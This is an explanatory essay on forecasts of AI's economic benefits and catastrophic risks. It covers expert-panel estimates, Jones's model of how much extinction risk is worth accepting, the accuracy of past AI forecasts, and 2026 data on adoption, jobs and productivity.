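The LEAP panel, a group of experts who are surveyed repeatedly, forecast major risks in May and June 2026 and benefits in the following weeks. It used the same scenarios of AI progress up to 2030 for both, so readers can compare the two sets of forecasts. "Catastrophe" here means AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

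| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts also put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. They attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both optimists and pessimists thought fast progress was dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which an AI-driven event kills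 at least 50 people or costs $100 billion.

Some harms would kill nobody and might not lower GDP. In the rapid scenario, for example, the experts estimated a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

About 2.5 million people died of the three diseases in 2023, and US life expectancy is now 79. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments alone would save the million or so extra lives a year, because these deaths persist mainly where people are poor and health systems are weak. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expects economic growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050, compared with about 2% in recent decades, and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. For developing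 economies, the median forecast is close to 6%, only modestly above the 4.4% of 2025. Some respondents feared that robots would bring factories back to rich countries and deprive poor countries of the industry through which they have usually grown.

The panel also estimated the average payment American chatbot users would require to give up AI for a month. The median forecast was $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. For 100 million users, $450 a month is $540 billion a year, or 1.7% of a $31 trillion economy, and hardly any of this value appears in GDP. However, a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the average, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

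The experts expect almost none of this to make people more satisfied with their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are 5.5 or 5.6, however AI develops. Respondents noted that the average hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. People may adapt to almost anything, or the scale may be poor at detecting large changes. In either case, an extra ten years of life would add little to the score, because the scale measures how people feel about their lives and not how long they live.

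### Jones's trade-off

To decide whether the benefits are worth the risk, one needs a common unit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the value people place on staying alive. In his simplest model, each year of using a powerful AI raises consumption per person by a rate g but carries a probability δ that everyone dies. Society should keep using the AI as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year, society should start using it only if the yearly risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%, and should never start if the risk is 2%.

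With a risk of 1%, it should start, and stop when v reaches 10. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar. How quickly this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra spending loses its value (the same γ as in the interest-rate formula). If c is consumption relative to today:

- With γ = 1, v = 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich, after 40 years. By then the risks add up to a 33% chance of extinction.
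- With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, after four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%.

The two cases differ so much because the benefit a person gets from a year of life has a ceiling in only one of them. With γ at 2, that benefit is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much the person consumes. With γ at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so a large enough increase in consumption can justify almost any gamble.

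Jones's second model puts all the extinction risk at the start and compares AI with an ordinary future in which consumption grows 2% a year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

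If incomes would otherwise stay flat, raising utility from 6 to its ceiling of 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, after Jones discounts the future, so the acceptable risk is half as large, or 7.1%. For someone with a γ of 2 or more, it hardly matters whether AI brings fast growth or the infinite output of the growth models.

Longer lives change the result because their value has no such ceiling. A second century of life is worth about as much as the first, and a lower risk of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher risk of dying from AI. Jones's example is extreme, since halving the death rate in his model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. LEAP's experts expect rapid progress to raise it from 85 to 95. With LEAP's life expectancies, permanent growth of 5% instead of 2%, and γ at 2, Jones's equations give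 an acceptable risk of about 9%. This falls to about 5% if the benefits arrive 25 years after the risk.

LEAP's experts estimate that rapid progress would add eight percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning any event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. In Jones's model, the death of a tenth of humanity counts as one-tenth of an extinction, so the added risk is equivalent to an extinction risk of between 0.8% and 8%. Since the acceptable extinction risk is 5 to 9%, rapid progress looks worthwhile on these inputs unless most of the catastrophes would kill nearly everyone and the benefits came late. With γ at 3, rapid progress would look less worthwhile.

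Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If Jones gives them much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, because extinction would destroy more of what he values. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. In his model, longer lives increase the number of people alive at any time, and with so little discounting, their added years outweigh nearly everything else. Someone who does not think a larger population is better in itself has little reason to accept the 91% figure.

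Jones says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and he leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of a pause. Houlden found an error in the code in August 2025, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases where the original did not. Many people would reject Jones's assumption that a 10% chance of losing everyone is no worse than the certain loss of one person in ten, because humanity could recover only from the second. Their view would lower the acceptable risk.

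Spending on safety may be easier to justify than a decision to use AI or to stop it. Jones's value for a year of life corresponds to about $10 million for a whole life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. This calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

### Numbers without a base rate

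Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by counting past cases, as geologists do for asteroids by counting craters. No technology has ever driven humanity extinct, and no one would have survived to record it if one had. Critics conclude that the percentages given for this risk reflect only the forecasters' mood, and that publishing them to a decimal place is misleading.

The usual reply is that decisions need some estimate. A government that lets companies build more powerful AI is acting as if the risk were acceptable, whether or not it has estimated it. Jones's model also makes the task easier, since one only has to judge whether the risk is above or below a limit, but published estimates fall on both sides. With γ at 2 and no gain in life expectancy, the limit for 10% growth is 4.9%. The XPT medians of 0.38% and 3% are below it, and AI Impacts' latest median of 10% is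 above it, although that figure includes disempowerment and has no deadline. To be useful, an estimate would have to be right to within a factor of two or three, and simple changes in wording have shifted answers by at least that much.

Averages of very small probabilities also tend to be too high, because answers can't fall below zero and careless ones mostly push the average up. This can explain only part of the gap between AI Impacts' means and medians, because a quarter of respondents to the latest survey gave a probability of 25% or more, too many to dismiss as careless.

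Agreement between estimates also adds little evidence if people take their numbers from each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 language models to AI Impacts' question, and warns that they probably echo published polls. Experts read the same polls, so their estimates may not be independent either.

Forecasts of extinction are also almost impossible to score. Nobody would be left to score them if humanity died out. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.6% chance of surviving to 2100 and the AI specialists gave it 97%, so survival would be only very slight evidence in favour of the superforecasters.

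The Forecasting Research Institute addresses this by testing the same people on questions that resolve sooner. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the XPT's questions, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Their results so far therefore give no reason to favor one group's extinction forecasts over the other's. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. This is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than either group did in 2022, but it is little evidence about whether such AI would kill anyone.

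## Combining the estimates and checking them against events

For a forecaster who wants one estimate for 2100, describing a few distinct futures and giving each a probability works better than averaging the published estimates. Acemoglu's result implies growth of about 2.1% a year if the normal rate is 2%, and *GATE* gives 30%. Their average is 16%, a rate that neither method supports. Task counts are most useful for the next decade of an ordinary future, and growth models for a future in which AI can do nearly all work.

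As with the scenario-weighted forecasts, each future counts in proportion to its probability. The result is a whole distribution:

chance that the economy ends up smaller than X = sum over all cases of (weight of the case × chance of ending up smaller than X in that case)

### A worked example to 2100

The weights here are invented only to show the arithmetic. For simplicity, each case has a single growth path, although a real estimate would include a range of paths for each.

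| Case | Weight | Growth, 2026–2100 | Size of the economy in 2100 | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 2.1% a year | 4.7 times today's | 2.6 |
| Faster | 30% | 3% a year | 8.9 times | 2.7 |
| Boom | 15% | 3% a year, except for 20 years at 20% | About 189 times | 28.4 |

The median is 4.7 because more than half of the probability is in the ordinary case. The mean is about 34, though none of the three cases ends near that value. The boom accounts for about 84% of the mean.

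The mean therefore depends heavily on details of the boom that nobody can know. If the boom lasted 30 years instead of 20, the economy would end up about 870 times as large, and the mean would rise from 34 to 136. The median would stay at 4.7, but it would jump to 8.9 if the weight of the ordinary case fell from 55% to 49%. A forecaster should report the mean, the median and the weights.

The 15% estimate for a boom should also have a stated basis. It could be the product of a 50% chance that AI able to do nearly all work arrives early enough and a 30% chance that such AI leads to a boom. Trends in AI capability help mainly in estimating the first probability, while growth models and arguments about materials, regulation and slow tasks help in estimating the second.

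Splitting the weight this way makes it easier to notice when a forecaster counts the same argument twice. Suppose the 30% already allows for slow adoption, but the forecaster then halves the 15% because firms adopt technology slowly. Moving the removed 7.5 percentage points to the ordinary case would cut the mean from 34 to 20.

Counting evidence twice can also push an estimate up. Suppose someone gives a boom a 15% chance and then learns of evidence that is twice as likely if a boom is coming. Their estimate should rise to 26%. If they read about the same evidence in three reports and treat each report as new evidence, it rises to 59%. This is a danger with AI forecasts because several share inputs.

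### Different headlines from the same beliefs

Two people could accept every number in the example and still seem to disagree completely. The last two rows of the table assume that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| Possible headline | Figure |
|---|---|
| Most likely growth rate | 2.1% a year |
| Average of the cases' growth rates | 3.2% a year |
| Growth rate that would produce the mean | 4.9% a year |
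| Chance of a boom | 15% |
| Gain from AI by 2100, using the median | About 8% |
| Gain from AI by 2100, using the mean | Nearly 8 times the output |

The date matters as much as the choice of average. The mean for 2050 is about 8 times today's output if the boom runs from 2030 to 2050, but only 1.8 times if it starts after 2050. The mean for 2100 is 34 times today's output in both cases.

The mean of output is also a poor guide to welfare, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. Suppose the population stays constant and everyone gets an equal share. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare (γ = 1), the gamble in the example is worth as much as a guaranteed economy 9.9 times today's size. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster as income rises (γ = 2), that figure drops to 6.6. In the second case, shrinking the boom from 189 times today's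 size to 30 times would lower the figure only from 6.6 to 6.4, although it would cut the mean from 34 to less than 10.

People would not get equal shares. The chance of extinction also needs to be listed separately, because a small chance hardly changes the mean or the median.

### How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Weights should change as forecasts come true or fail. Forecasts of what AI can do have the longest record so far, because developers publish test results every few months.

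At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began collecting predictions for 2025, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
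| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

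The forecasters did well on most of the tests. The test they predicted worst was Cybench, where the best score had been 35%. They expected it to rise by 27 points, but it rose by 47. Some had assumed that companies would hesitate to publish high scores in cybersecurity.

The forecasters did worse on questions about risk. OpenAI rated the dangers of its models by level. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. Measured by squared error, these forecasts were slightly less accurate than answering 50% to each question would have been. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and OpenAI itself decided when a level had changed.

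The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of almost two. Part of the reason was an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Accurate predictions of AI test results support short timelines less than they appear to. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later. As Epoch AI points out, someone can predict rapid gains on tests and still believe that the tests are a poor guide to when AI will replace workers.

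An AI model came close to the LEAP panel's end-of-2026 forecast of task length within weeks. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

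The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. AI went from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030, which implies that each later doubling would take more than two years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. The simpler explanation is that people forecast distant years too cautiously, though some of the experts may have had a reason to expect such a slowdown.

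Forecasts based on computing power also now seem too late. Cotra's 2020 method gave a median date of 2053 for AGI, and Davidson's 2023 version, which accounted for AI speeding up its own development, gave 2043. Neither date has arrived yet, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, even 2043 feels late.

Forecasters who grade their own work have found more mixed results. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $20 billion. But AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the company's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted, and that AI sped up research less than expected. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024. A 53% hit rate would be excellent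 for events with a 20% chance but poor for events with a 90% chance, so without a probability for each prediction, readers can't tell whether the publishers were overconfident.

Together, these results are a good reason to raise the probability that very capable AI arrives well before 2100, but they provide almost no evidence about how fast the economy would grow once it did.

### Adoption, jobs and productivity in 2026

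The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. Electric motors and personal computers began to raise productivity at about that level of adoption. Judging by those technologies, a large effect on productivity in 2026 would be surprising.

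Using AI can mean anything from drafting a few emails to running a department. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June.

Software is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

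Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding AI agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although the number of new apps grew in most of the marketplaces.

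Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, near the bottom of the range GATE permits. With that elasticity, the equal-weight formula used for slow tasks implies that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise output by only 26% if everyone kept their old job. If people moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise to about 2.5 times its original level. Programmers who no longer write much code can learn to review it, so releases could catch up somewhat even if AI got no better.

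This is strong evidence that gains on one task can be much larger than gains in finished products. It is weaker evidence about AI's total value, because the data measure quality only indirectly and leave out software that companies write for their own use. The size of the coding gain is also in dispute. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study by Daniotti and colleagues in which AI had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, with all of the gain among experienced programmers. Most of the autonomous tools in the GitHub data had not yet spread by then, so both studies may be right about their own periods.

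The employment data show a possible effect on one group and little overall. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, estimate that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Carollo and colleagues describe the labour-market effects so far as small and somewhat mixed. Both findings can be true. If the affected group held 2% of all jobs, for example, a 19% shortfall would be less than 0.4% of total employment.

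US productivity growth has been fairly good but has not clearly sped up. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, but Mutikani cautions that quarterly figures are volatile (*US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, 2026). Growth has averaged 2.2% since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

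That improvement of 0.7 percentage points is about what Aghion and Bunel expect from AI, but Carollo and colleagues think it probably reflects causes older than generative AI. The timing supports their view, since the period begins almost three years before ChatGPT and the latest year was no better than the average since 2019.

Revisions to productivity data can be larger than the effect economists are looking for. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That 0.2-point change exceeds Acemoglu's estimate of AI's entire yearly effect on output, about 0.12 points. The productivity figure for the third quarter of 2026 may well rise too, since the government has raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4%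 to 4.3% (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026).

Even with perfect data, it would take a long time to confirm a small effect. Suppose productivity growth normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An extra 1.5 points a year, as in Goldman Sachs's estimate, would stand out from this variation after about four years, while an extra 0.12 points would take more than 600 years to stand out as clearly.

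### What each method implied for 2026

| Method | What it implied | How it compares with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's task count | About 0.12 pp of extra output growth a year | Compatible, but too small to detect |
| Goldman Sachs's dated forecasts | No measurable effect on US growth until about 2027 | Compatible |
| Aghion and Bunel's comparison with electricity | 1.3 pp of extra growth within a few years | No speed-up yet |
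| Kapoor and Narayanan's slow adoption | Better AI, with slow changes in how firms work | Fits most firms, but not the growth of AI companies' revenue |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | US growth of 2.5% a year on average in 2025–2029 | Too early to judge |
| *GATE*, default run | $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025 and world growth of 23% in 2027 | Investment was a small fraction of that |

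Models of full automation make no prediction for 2026, because AI can't yet do nearly all work. Bond yields don't give a usable forecast for a single year either. The data so far are evidence against an immediate boom, but they do little to show whether the small or large estimates for 2100 are more accurate.

AI companies' revenue is a partial exception, since it grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. At the end of 2025 it was $30.4 billion, still only about 0.1% of the US economy. Three more years of 4.8-fold growth would bring it to about $3.4 trillion, or 11%. Revenue therefore can't keep growing at that rate for long without either a visible change in the whole economy or large losses for AI companies' customers.

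### Observations that would change an estimate

In his essay for AI Frontiers, Shenk suggests indicators for three disputes. For the dispute over whether AI can do hard tasks, he would watch wages. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep theirs, AI is probably doing only the easy work that Acemoglu describes. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain, AI is probably learning the harder work too. Wages are an imperfect indicator, though, because a shortage of workers or a higher minimum wage can also shrink the gaps.

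To see whether institutions hold AI back, a forecaster could follow its adoption in regulated fields such as health care. Rapid adoption there would support the larger estimates, especially if hospitals used AI for whole procedures instead of paperwork. If adoption stalled wherever licensing and liability apply, the forecaster should lower the estimate for the next decade. If those rules also seemed likely to last, the forecaster should lower the chance of a boom too.

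The most important indicator for 2100 is whether AI speeds up discovery. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Shenk would look for more patents per dollar of research spending, a shorter time from the start of research to the first patent, and more successful drug trials. Above all, he would check whether research output starts to rise with computing power instead of the number of researchers. As of May 2026, he saw no upturn in scientific productivity.

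Patent applications could multiply without a similar rise in useful inventions, since the software data suggest that AI can multiply lines of code without producing proportionally more useful programs. Successful trials, cheaper batteries or higher crop yields would be better evidence than patent counts, although they take longer to appear. The direct measurements of automated AI research would give an earlier signal, but only for that field.

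GDP can be misleading during an investment boom, because building a data centre adds to output immediately, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. Rugaber reports that many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centres for pushing up prices, and that smartphone prices rose in October at their fastest pace on record. Higher output per hour outside the technology industry, sustained for several years, would be much better evidence of a lasting gain than GDP growth.

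The Tribune reported that labour's share of US output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Models of full automation predict a falling share, but a fall could have many other causes. It would be stronger evidence of automation if the share fell quickly while growth sped up, and if it fell most in the industries that used AI most.

Forecasters can decide beforehand how much an observation should change their minds. In the example to 2100, suppose the test is whether US productivity growth averages more than 3% from 2027 to 2030. Let the chance of this, also invented, be 5% in the ordinary case, 30% in the faster case and 60% in the boom.

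| | Today | If growth exceeds 3% | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 55% | 13% | 66% |
| Faster case | 30% | 43% | 26% |
| Boom | 15% | 43% | 8% |
| Median size of the economy in 2100 | 4.7 times | 8.9 times | 4.7 times |
| Mean size | 34 times | 87 times | 20 times |

Strong growth would almost triple the estimated chance of a boom, while weak growth would only halve it, because a boom could still begin after 2030. Even after four years of weak growth, the boom scenario would account for more than 70% of the mean.
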